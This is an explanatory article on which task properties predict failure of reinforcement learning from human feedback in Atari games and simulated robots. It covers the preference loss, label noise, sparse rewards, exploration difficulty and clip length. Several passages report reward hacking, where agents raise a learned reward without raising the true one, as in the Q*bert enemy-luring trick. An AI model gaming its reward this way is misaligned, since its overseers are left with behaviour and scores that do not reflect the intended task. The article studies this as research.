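# Which task properties predict failure of learning rewards from human feedback

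## How is a reward learned from human feedback, and what counts as failure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a robot arm, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number measuring how well things went. Its rule for choosing actions is called the policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Usually an engineer writes the reward as a formula. This is easy for a video game, which already keeps score, but often much harder for other tasks. People can recognize a clean table or a helpful answer, but few could define either in terms of camera pixels or strings of text.

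Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the reward formula with human judgments. People compare examples of the agent's behaviour, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's output. The method became widely known through ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but its early applications were in games and control problems. Its failures are still easiest to see there, because researchers can hide the true reward (the actual measure of success, such as a game's score) from the agent during training, then use it to check what the agent learned.

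RLHF works well on some tasks and badly on others, and several properties of a task may explain why. Progress may be too rare to show up in a short video, the agent may never reach the goal, or the person judging may be unable to tell whether it did. Attributing a failure to any one of these properties takes some care, because the method has several parts and each can fail separately.

### The training loop

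*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of the method that much later work builds on. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recording and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. Every other answer is recorded as a preference label. The reward model trains on these labels, and the policy trains on the rewards that the model predicts. The system then cuts new clips from the changed policy's behaviour.

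The labellers were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Those judging Atari games first played the game for five minutes. They were told to choose the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives left. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, so a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

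Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the loop for 500 rounds in a follow-up experiment, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In each round, the agent took 100,000 steps while the reward model stayed fixed. Between rounds, the reward model trained on a growing set of labelled pairs. The largest labelling schedule supplied 6,800 labels, each covering two clips of 25 steps. The labels therefore covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1%. The reward model had to estimate rewards for the remaining steps from their similarity to the labelled clips.

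The loop repeats because an improving agent reaches situations that the early clips never showed, and the early labels carry little information about them. An agent that trains on an outdated reward model can also start reward hacking, which means behaving in ways that raise the learned reward without raising the true one.

### From comparisons to a reward

People judge whole clips, whereas the agent needs a number at every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for scoring items from paired comparisons, connects the two. The reward model assigns a number to each step, and adding these up over clip A and clip B gives two sums, R(A) and R(B). The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

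P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Suppose the sums are 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, and 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) is about 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how likely the stronger one is to win.

Training then adjusts the reward model so that the labels people actually gave become probable. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

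loss = −Σ ( μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) )

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The two values of μ record the answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose A, 0 and 1 if the person chose B, and one half each for a tie. In the example, a person who picks A adds 0.13 to the loss. A person who picks B adds 2.13, which gives training a strong push to narrow the gap or reverse it. A tie adds 1.13, and it would add least, 0.69, if the two sums were equal, so ties pull the sums together.

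The Bradley–Terry model allows for error, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a model of a noisy labeller. But it predicts almost no errors when one clip is much better than the other, and real people sometimes press the wrong key even on an obvious pair. Both Atari teams therefore assumed a 10% chance that the answer is random. Half of the random answers land on A, so the prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 0.84. This assumption matters most when the model strongly favours one clip, because a single wrong label could otherwise add an arbitrarily large amount to the loss and distort the whole reward model. The assumption limits that amount to about 3.0.

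A comparison also does not record how much better the preferred clip was. Ibarz and colleagues point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only from pairs that happen to link these values. The label also does not show which moment in the clip decided the preference, so the model has to infer that from many overlapping comparisons.

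### What counts as failure

The usual test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it, let the policy act, and add up the true reward it collects. Kaufmann and colleagues call this the rollout method. The total is hard to interpret without a comparison, and three comparisons are useful.

The most important comparison is with the same agent trained directly on the true reward. If that agent fails too, the learned reward did not cause the failure. In the driving game Enduro, for example, Christiano and colleagues' agent struggled even with the real score, because random driving seldom overtakes another car. Ibarz and colleagues later scored 1,600 with a different learning algorithm and a similar number of preference labels, so the earlier agent's score of 0 did not mean that people cannot teach Enduro by comparing clips.

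An agent with a learned reward can succeed without matching this baseline. Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because the true reward gives information at every step while labels cover less than 1% of steps. A learned reward can also outperform the true one. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues got slightly better results with 1,400 synthetic labels, which a program computes from the true reward, than with the true reward itself. They tentatively suggest that the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, and so guides the agent earlier. No fixed cutoff separates a shortfall from a failure, but a large gap is a clear failure. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the agent trained by Ibarz and colleagues scored an average of 500 with the learned reward and 12,400 with the true one.

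A second comparison is with pure imitation, in which the agent copies demonstrations (recordings of an expert doing the task) and uses no reward. If an agent trained on both demonstrations and preference labels does worse than pure imitation, it would have done better to ignore the labels. This test is harder to pass when the expert is better. In Pong, the expert lost clearly, with an average score of −8, so beating the demonstrations proves little.

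An agent that performs no better than a random policy has learned nothing usable. Ibarz and colleagues summarised their game results on a scale from 0, for a random policy, to 1, for the best result that any of their own set-ups reached. This scale is useful for comparing the set-ups with one another, but it can hide a failure that they all share, since none of them trained on the true reward.

Nobody has a true reward for the tasks that motivate RLHF, so the learned reward can't be compared with one. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and could judge the result only by watching it. Most of what is known about failure therefore comes from tasks that did not need human feedback, and we can only infer that it applies to tasks that do.

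### Four causes of failure

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible reasons an agent falls short. The reward model may not fit the labels. The agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, even if that reward is sound. The labels may be wrong because someone misread a clip or hit the wrong key. Or the labeller may want something other than what the true reward measures, and label accordingly.

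Synthetic labels separate these causes into two pairs. A program looks up the true reward in each clip and marks the clip with more reward as preferred, so the labels contain no mistakes and reflect no other aim. If the agent fails with synthetic labels, the cause is the reward model's fit or the agent itself. If it succeeds with them but fails with human labels, the cause is labelling mistakes or a difference of aims.

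To check whether failures came from the reward model or the agent, Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the points fall on a straight line, the two rewards agree apart from scale and a constant. With synthetic labels, most games came reasonably close, and the team ruled out poor fit as the main problem. That conclusion seems a little strong, because they used behaviour from their most successful training runs, and the plots don't show how the model would have scored situations the agent never reached.

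To separate the effect of labelling mistakes from that of labellers' aims differing from the game's score, the team corrupted synthetic labels at known rates. Their human labellers had erred on 5 to 10% of pairs. Synthetic errors at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the labellers' aims also differed from the score. They marked down clips in which the character died, which the score does not punish, and the agent became passive.

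However, random label errors may not represent human errors well. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models labellers who err more often when two clips look alike, such as when they differ only in a barely visible ball. These errors are harmless if similar clips are about equally good, but if success depends on a small difference, the errors fall where correct labels matter most, and a test that spreads errors evenly will underestimate the damage.

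It is harder to call a label an error when the labeler's aim differs from the one the true reward measures. In a user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true reward printed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. Those labels are wrong when measured against the true reward, but if the designers wanted a robot that moves well, the fault is in the true reward.

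On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as synthetic labels generated by a program. The one exception was a four-legged robot, which learned better from human labellers, whom the team had told to prefer clips where it stood upright. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one method averaged 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human labels over seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. Scores on most of the seven barely changed, but the score on one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

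Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies test new algorithms on simulated feedback, perhaps because collecting answers from people brings delays and uneven quality. This limits how well those studies can predict failure. Tests with accurate synthetic labels can reveal that a task's rewards are too rare or that the agent cannot reach the goal, but not that people misjudge what they see, because a program produces the labels without relying on human perception.

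### Robots and language models

In robotics, the loop has changed since 2018. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how many reward models of 2025 and 2026 learn not only from comparisons but also from demonstrations and progress labels, which are numbers for how much of the task is done. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They labelled progress in expert demonstrations by elapsed time, so the halfway point of a recording counts as 0.5. Failed attempts have no such scale, so for those they used comparisons, which a program generated without new human labels. The program ranks an expert's recording above a failed attempt at the same task, a recording that matches the instruction above one of a different task, and a recording played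 forwards above one that runs partly in reverse.

Labeling errors then come more from a faulty rule than from a tired person. Zhang and colleagues observe that real progress is uneven. A robot may spend a long time searching or lining up a part while clock-based labels keep rising.

With language models, a person or another language model with suitable instructions compares two whole answers to the same prompt and picks one. The loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, but with one score per answer instead of a sum over steps. In the standard design, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), that score is the reward model's output at the answer's last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and training discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

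Lambert lists further differences: the policy starts as a capable pretrained model instead of a random one, an answer usually does not determine the next prompt, and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The floor for judging failure is therefore the model before RLHF instead of random behaviour. Often there is no true-reward baseline. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can train on that check directly. Lambert treats RLHF as the tool for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

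## Which Atari games did it fail on?

The original experiments by Christiano and colleagues and the follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues used the same training loop and together covered ten Atari 2600 games. Agents failed most clearly on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they made no progress from preference labels alone. In Seaquest, Breakout and Hero, agents learned something but scored far below the same agent trained on the true reward. Which games agents fail on depends on the learning algorithm and on whether demonstrations are used, and on some of these games an agent trained on the true reward also fails.

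### Seven games and eight robot tasks

Christiano and colleagues took seven games from earlier work on deep reinforcement learning: the shooting games Beamrider, Space Invaders and Seaquest, the ball games Pong and Breakout, the driving game Enduro, and Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. They covered the on-screen score with a black box so that the reward model could not read it. They also withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, because those reveal what the player should avoid. For each game, they trained three times with synthetic labels, three times with the true reward, and only once with human labels, using 5,500 of them.

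The method worked more consistently on eight simulated robot tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 labels per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The true rewards in these tasks are simple formulas based on positions, distances and speeds, and most change whenever the robot moves. Two clips therefore usually differ in reward, so most comparisons provide some information. In many Atari games, by contrast, long stretches of play earn no reward.

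In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on synthetic labels never matched those trained on the true reward, although they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders. In Seaquest and Q*bert, they reached about the same level, but more slowly. In Beamrider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to the true reward. Human labels usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

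Q*bert and Enduro were exceptions to this pattern. With human labels, the agent never cleared Q*bert's first level, and the team suspected that short clips of the game confuse people. In Enduro, human labels gave better results than synthetic labels or the true reward, because people also credited attempts at overtaking.

### Nine games, with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations. They added three games that agents rarely play well without demonstrations: Montezuma's Revenge, the detective game Private Eye, and Hero, in which the player blows up walls in a maze to rescue people. An expert game tester recorded three to nine games of each title.

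The team compared four set-ups. One agent only imitated the expert, one learned only from preference labels, and one used both. The fourth used both plus automatic labels. A program made these by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better, which added up to 1,000 labels. The number of ordinary labels was 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. The team ran each combination three times with synthetic labels. With human labels, it did one run per game and schedule, always with demonstrations.

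The table compares the best-equipped of these agents, which was trained on demonstrations, automatic labels and 6,800 synthetic labels, to the same agent trained on demonstrations and the true reward.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Learned as share of true | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% | 74,374 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% | 38 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% | 71,023 |
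| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% | 641 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% | 89,210 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% | 33,220 |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% | 16,204 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% | 72,415 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | – | −8 |

(Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a percentage would mean little.)

Seaquest is the worst result by this measure and Private Eye one of the best, but the order changes without demonstrations. Agents that had only preference labels made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge, and additional labels did not help in Hero. The Private Eye score in the table depends heavily on the expert's demonstrations. With demonstrations and ordinary labels, the agent did worse in that game than one that only imitated the expert, and only the automatic labels, which also come from the demonstrations, made up the loss. In the other eight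 games, adding preference labels to demonstrations did better than imitation alone, so Private Eye is the only failure if failure means doing worse than imitation.

### The learning algorithm changes the list

Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with A3C, an algorithm that directly adjusts the probability of each action. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and usually picks the best one, but occasionally moves at random. They compared their scores without demonstrations to the earlier scores, and the left half of the next table gives both, for 5,500 labels with A3C and 6,800 with DQN. The right half comes from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, in which Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) trained both algorithms on the true reward instead of a learned one, for the same 50 million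 steps.

| Game | Labels, A3C | Labels, DQN | True reward, A3C | True reward, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 6,130 | 4,653 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 322 | 86 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 348 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 15,008 | 5,259 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,681 | 1,181 |

Comparing the algorithms within each half is safer than comparing the halves, because the game settings differ and Ibarz and colleagues used a later, improved DQN. The improvements can affect scores substantially. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists Enduro scores of 476 for the original DQN, 2,077 for one improved version and −82 for A3C.

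In Enduro, A3C learned nothing from either synthetic labels or the true reward, whereas DQN learned from both. In Q*bert and Beamrider, A3C scored higher than DQN with both. So the differences between the two studies on these three games probably have little to do with how the reward was learned. A3C failed in Enduro because it didn't discover that overtaking earns points. When Bellemare and colleagues gave it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, its score rose from 0 to 749.

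Breakout doesn't fit this pattern, as A3C scored far higher than DQN with the true reward but far lower with labels. This may be chance, because the score depends heavily on whether an agent discovers that it can tunnel the ball behind the bricks, and results varied widely from run to run. On two other games, DQN scored higher with half as many labels, going from 5,800 to 7,800 on Q*bert and from 3,000 to 4,000 on Beamrider. Fewer labels should not help, so differences of this size may be noise.

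Seaquest looks much less like a failure when agents have no demonstrations. They scored 1,000 to 1,200 with a learned reward and 1,181 to 1,681 with the true one. The 12,400 in the earlier table came from an agent that had both the true reward and the expert's demonstrations. Most of the shortfall in Seaquest therefore appears only when the agent has demonstrations, which it could build on with the true reward but not with the learned one. Ibarz and colleagues report that their agent never learned to bring the submarine up for air, which capped its score in every set-up.

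### A different way of learning the reward

The failures also change when the agent still uses reinforcement learning but its reward model is trained on a different kind of data. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) saved 12 recordings of an agent at successive stages of training and ranked them by game score. Their reward model learned to give higher totals to clips from better-ranked recordings. A new agent then trained on that reward with no further labels. Ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons, while the earlier studies used thousands.

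The new agent beat the best recording it had learned from in seven of eight games. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best recording had reached 13,235. It scored 221 on Breakout and 32,346 on Q*bert, above the 85 and 14,000 that Ibarz and colleagues reached with expert demonstrations. On Seaquest it scored 747, while their agent scored 500 with demonstrations and 1,000 without them. These figures are the best of three runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

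Brown and colleagues attribute the Hero result to the game's complexity and to a reward model that did not extrapolate well. In a separate test with recordings of novice human players, their method also scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and lost to the best novice in Ms. Pac-Man. All three games combine a maze with several competing objectives, such as collecting things while avoiding enemies. This combination is a plausible common cause that looking only at exploration difficulty would miss, but it remains a guess because the team did not vary the number of objectives while keeping the rest of a game the same.

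The high Q*bert score is also not reliable evidence of a good reward model, because a poor one can produce a high score by luck. The agent had found a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that appears in none of the recordings, and the learned reward tracked the game's score poorly.

The same team also asked crowd workers to rank the recordings by eye. On Enduro, only 59% of their majority judgments were correct, where guessing would give 50%, and the agent scored 0.03. The team blames the labels, but accuracy was nearly as low on Beamrider (63%), where the agent scored 3,457, slightly more than with perfect rankings. Overall accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of the agent's score without knowing which pairs the workers got wrong.

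Later comparisons have focused more on other tasks. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a labelling platform that can load recordings from 26 Atari games. They collected crowd labels for 30 tasks, partly because most earlier benchmarks had used only synthetic labels. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares kinds of feedback over five runs on each of ten tasks. Six involve simulated walking, swimming or running, three involve driving, one involves robot manipulation, and none is an Atari game. Five of the six movement tasks use the same kinds of robot as the 2017 study, where the method already worked well.

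### Sorting the games by property

Bellemare and colleagues classified the Atari games by how hard they are to explore, without considering human feedback. They called a game easy if an agent can reach a high score by mostly choosing the action it currently estimates to be best and occasionally moving at random. Among the easy games, they marked those with a "score exploit", in which agents collect points without pursuing the game's stated goal. They divided the hard games by whether rewards are dense or sparse. The table lists their classes alongside what Ibarz and colleagues found two years later.

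| Game | Exploration and rewards | Did demonstrations help? | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | easy | little | human labels clearly worse than synthetic |
| Breakout | easy | little | human labels clearly worse than synthetic |
| Enduro | easy | no, they hurt | expert weaker than the trained agents |
| Space Invaders | easy | not tested | |
| Beamrider | easy, score exploit | little | human labels better than synthetic |
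| Seaquest | easy, score exploit | little, possibly harmful | agent never resurfaces |
| Q*bert | hard, dense | greatly | |
| Hero | hard, dense | greatly | reward hacking with a frozen reward model |
| Private Eye | hard, sparse | greatly | many ties; reward hacking with a frozen reward model |
| Montezuma's Revenge | hard, sparse | greatly | many ties; reward hacking with a frozen reward model; very sensitive to wrong labels; human labels clearly worse |

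The four games that gained greatly from demonstrations are the same four that are in the hard classes. If four of the nine games had gained by chance, the probability of this match would be 1 in 126. Ibarz and colleagues picked Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge because earlier agents had needed demonstrations there, so this figure overstates the evidence. Q*bert was the only fresh test. Among the six games carried over from 2017, it was the only hard one and the only one that gained greatly, a match that would occur by chance one time in six.

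Still, exploration difficulty seems to predict which games go wrong without demonstrations better than any other property does. If an agent never explores far enough to succeed, people have no clips of success to prefer. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent may need thousands of actions before its first positive reward, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). To leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors.

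The property predicts trouble for reinforcement learning in general, though. Bellemare and colleagues found that A3C and DQN, trained on the true reward without demonstrations, both had average scores below 0.1 on Montezuma's Revenge and below 100 on Private Eye. The lack of progress from preference labels on these games is therefore almost no evidence against the labels.

Agents can make progress on these games. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), DQN agents trained with the true reward and a bonus for novelty scored 15,806 on Private Eye and 3,706 on Montezuma's Revenge. The method in *First return, then explore* (2020) later beat the average human score on all 11 Atari games that researchers still considered unsolved or hard to explore. Neither method used a learned reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if preference labels replaced the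 score.

The classification is limited because exploration difficulty depends partly on the agent. Enduro is classified as easy, and it is for DQN, but A3C scored 0 on it until it received the novelty bonus. Using exploration difficulty to predict failure therefore requires measuring it with the learning algorithm that will be used.

### What nine games can separate

Montezuma's Revenge has sparse rewards and hard exploration, its clips often tie, a few wrong labels do serious harm, and labellers wanted something other than the score. Any of these could explain a poor result, and several probably contribute. Private Eye shares the first three. None of the other seven games has sparse rewards in this classification, so there is no game in the data whose rewards are sparse but easy to find.

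Hero and Private Eye are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both are hard to explore, but rewards are dense in Hero and rare in Private Eye. If rare rewards were the main obstacle to learning from labels, the agent should have come closer to the true-reward score in Hero. With demonstrations, it reached 33% of that score in Hero and 122% in Private Eye. I would not read this as evidence that rare rewards are harmless, because the games differ in many other ways and the Private Eye agent relied heavily on the expert.

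Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, would have been a better test of whether rare rewards cause failure. Bellemare and colleagues class it with Montezuma's Revenge as a hard exploration game with sparse rewards, yet DQN scored 31 on it with the true reward, close to the best score of 33 among the agents compared in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*. If DQN failed on Freeway with preference labels, exploration would be an unlikely reason, and the rarity of rewards would be the main suspected cause. Neither team included the game. Every Atari game keeps a score, so no choice of games could test a task whose outcome nobody can check.

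A second weakness is the small number of runs, especially with human labels. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, ran an implementation of the 2017 method 15 times on each of several very small tasks, with synthetic labels. Some runs reached expert level while others did little better than random behaviour. Since results can vary this much between runs, the failure on Q*bert with human labels in one run is only weak evidence. Ibarz and colleagues did not see this failure again. Human and synthetic labels gave similar results on Q*bert in their experiments, although their agent also used demonstrations and a different learning algorithm.

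Agents trained on comparisons beat the expert in Pong and Enduro, which shows that preference labels can teach those games. A single failure is weaker evidence, because another algorithm, more labels or a luckier start might have succeeded, as the history of Enduro illustrates.

Freire and colleagues designed their tasks to change one property at a time, so that researchers can find out which property causes a failure. In one task, Branching, the agent chooses between two options ten times in a row, and a single wrong choice leads to a dead end, so random behaviour finds the reward about once in 1,024 attempts. The preference-based agent did worse on this task than agents that learned from demonstrations. Its score rose when the team made it act at random 10% of the time, and also when they added a bonus for unfamiliar situations. Because the labels contained no mistakes and the agent did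 not have to interpret a screen, these results are clearer evidence than the Atari scores that poor exploration causes failure.

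## What happens when short clips show little progress?

Even an agent that reaches rewards may learn little from preference labels, because a comparison of two short clips can leave out most of the relevant information. If rewards are rare, there may be none in either clip. The label also doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. And a person who sees less than two seconds of play may not know what the agent did just before the clip or will do just after it.

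### Pairs with nothing to prefer

When neither clip contains a reward, the synthetic label is a tie. The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so the best a reward model can do on a tie is give each clip a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.693). The lower bound on the average loss is therefore about 0.693 times the share of labels that are ties. Ibarz and colleagues tracked this bound during training and found a high proportion of ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

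The floor is harmless in itself, but it makes the loss hard to interpret. If 98% of pairs tie, a perfect reward model would have a loss of about 0.68, while a useless one that predicts the same reward everywhere would have a loss of 0.69. In the Atari experiments, the loss came close to the floor in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from labels alone. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the floor, yet the agent learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously, so a single point often decided the synthetic label for two nearly identical clips. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned that crashes are bad.

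When rewards are rare, few labels may be useful. If all rewards are equal, a pair of clips is informative only when exactly one of them contains a reward. If 1% of clips contain a reward throughout training and the system picks both clips independently at random, the chance of an informative pair is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. The largest Atari schedule, with 6,800 labels, would then yield about 135 informative pairs. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, a person would work for about nine hours and see about 15 informative pairs an hour.

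If 5% of all labels are wrong, and mistakes are as likely on ties as on other pairs, there will be 340 wrong labels. About 333 of them will be on ties, where the person picks a winner although there is none, so wrong labels will outnumber informative pairs by five to two. Mistakes on ties favour one clip or the other at random and partly cancel out, whereas correct labels on informative pairs always favour the clip with the higher reward. But with only a few hundred labels, the reward model may still learn an accidental pattern, such as where the character happens to stand. The result also depends heavily on people making mistakes on ties. If they made mistakes only on informative pairs, at the same 5% rate, just 7 of those 135 labels would be wrong.

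The calculation may explain why mistake rates of 5 to 10% did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge, since most other games have fewer ties and correct labels easily outnumber wrong ones. Private Eye fits this explanation less well, because it also has many ties. Mistakes may have done little further harm there because preference labels already made the agent worse than pure imitation in the set-up used for this test.

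Ties still provide some information, since they show that whatever differs between two clips does not affect the reward. Christiano and colleagues argue that this information is significant as long as ties are not too common. A short calculation supports this. The less predictable an answer is, the more information it can carry. If no pairs tie and each clip wins half the time, an answer carries 1 bit. If half the pairs tie, it carries 1.5 bits, because there are three possible answers. If 98% tie, it carries only 0.16 bits. Ties never made up a large majority of the labels in the 2017 study, but that study included neither Montezuma's Revenge nor Private Eye.

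Another option is to give ties a probability of their own. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies two such models to language models. In one of them, the Rao–Kupper model, a clip has to beat the other by a margin α:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − (R(A) − R(B))))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. If α is 3 and the totals are equal, each clip wins with probability about 0.05 and a tie has probability about 0.91. A tie then adds 0.10 to the loss instead of 0.693. This makes the loss easier to interpret and may improve the fit, but it doesn't create new informative pairs. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a similar model but used no human-labelled data that included ties.

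### How much better is the better clip?

A single label doesn't show how much better one clip is than another, but inconsistency among human labels can help estimate this. If people choose a reward of 11 over one of 10 only slightly more than half the time but always choose 100 over 10, the Bradley–Terry model assigns a wider gap to the second pair. Synthetic labels always favour the higher total, so they don't provide this information.

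The reward model can still learn about the size of rewards from clips that contain several of them. If the labeler prefers a clip with one reward of 100 to a clip with three rewards of 10, the large reward must be worth more than three small ones. But if only three small rewards fit into a 1.7-second clip, no direct comparison can show that the large one is worth ten of them. The game would need rewards of intermediate size to compare the two indirectly.

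In Seaquest, the submarine must surface to refill its limited air supply. The player can also collect divers and bring them to the surface, which earns much more than shooting an enemy. Ibarz and colleagues partly blame their agent's failure to surface on the labels, which did not capture this difference.

They also blame their decision to hide the end of each game from the agent, so that it experienced play as one continuous game. The synthetic labels instead included a small penalty for each ending. An agent that stayed underwater eventually ran out of air and received this penalty, but the extra time it had to shoot enemies was worth more than the penalty. Staying underwater was therefore a reasonable response to the modified game, even with a good reward model. Showing the agent when each game ends, while keeping the same labels, would show how much each cause contributed.

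Short clips may have made judging harder for human labellers. Christiano and colleagues told their labellers to judge only the events they saw in the clip. A clip of a submarine rising shows no points being scored, and the benefit comes later, so labellers would probably prefer a clip of an enemy being hit.

One possible remedy is to ask for a number for each clip instead of a comparison between clips. Christiano and colleagues tested this by training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward. On simulated robots this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because rewards varied so widely in scale that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari games, neither approach was consistently better. However, the team had limited each Atari reward to between −1 and 1, so the totals contained little information about reward size, and the result is weak evidence about whether that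 information would help.

### Judging a moment without its context

A person may also fail to understand a clip and answer "can't tell". According to the 2017 study's instructions for a pole-balancing task, many such answers were likely when the pole was off the side of the screen, and many ties were likely when it had fallen over. Counting ties and "can't tell" answers separately is useful because a tie suggests that nothing worth judging happened, while "can't tell" suggests that something was missing from the clip or the camera's view.

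Christiano and colleagues suspected such confusion in Q*bert, and Ibarz and colleagues later found a smaller problem with short clips of that game. Over 25 steps, a reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but a model trained on synthetic labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models tracked the game's score well, so people's difficulty with fine distinctions in short clips did little harm in that experiment.

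Longer clips provide more context but take longer to watch. On simulated robot tasks in the 2017 study, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, so the team chose the shortest length where this held.

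When rewards are rare, this trade-off can favour longer clips, as the earlier example shows. Suppose each clip is ten times as long, or 17 seconds, and the person watches the same total footage, which gives 680 pairs. If rewards are spread independently, about 9.6% of clips contain at least one, and about 17% of pairs contain a reward in only one clip. That makes roughly 118 informative pairs, slightly fewer than the original 135, while a 5% error rate produces 34 wrong labels instead of 340. But the reward model must identify which of 250 steps led to the preference, instead of which of 25.

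### Newer work on clip length

Recent theory seems at first to favour short clips. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analyses an evaluator who gives a yes-or-no answer on each segment of an attempt. For an attempt of H steps, cut into m equal segments, the bound on how much reward the agent loses while learning grows with

exp(H r / 2m)

where r is the highest possible reward per step. If H × r is 24, this factor is about 160,000 for one long segment and 2.7 for twelve short ones. A long segment with a high total gets a "yes" almost every time, so the answer reveals little. If the evaluator reports the total instead, the length hardly matters. Simulations in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), with up to 24 segments per attempt and 20 runs per setting, show the same pattern.

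These results apply when totals are too large for a yes-or-no answer to separate. When rewards are rare, the totals are instead too small, since most are zero. The theory therefore supports short clips for tasks with frequent rewards, such as running, but not for games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, consider both sides of the trade-off. Their agent learns directly from comparisons, without a reward model, and they assume that an evaluator judges both what happens in a clip and how promising its ending looks. They bound the error in estimating how good a policy is by

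√(L log(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) ν

Here L is the clip length and N is the total number of steps the evaluator watches. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and ν is the largest error in the evaluator's guess about what happens after the clip. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Longer clips increase the first term because fewer fit into N steps, but they reduce the second because the evaluator's guess matters less.

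The team tested clips of 5 to 40 steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with six viewing budgets. The best clip length increased with the budget, as the formula predicts. A program supplied the preferences, so the test did not measure how well people understand short clips.

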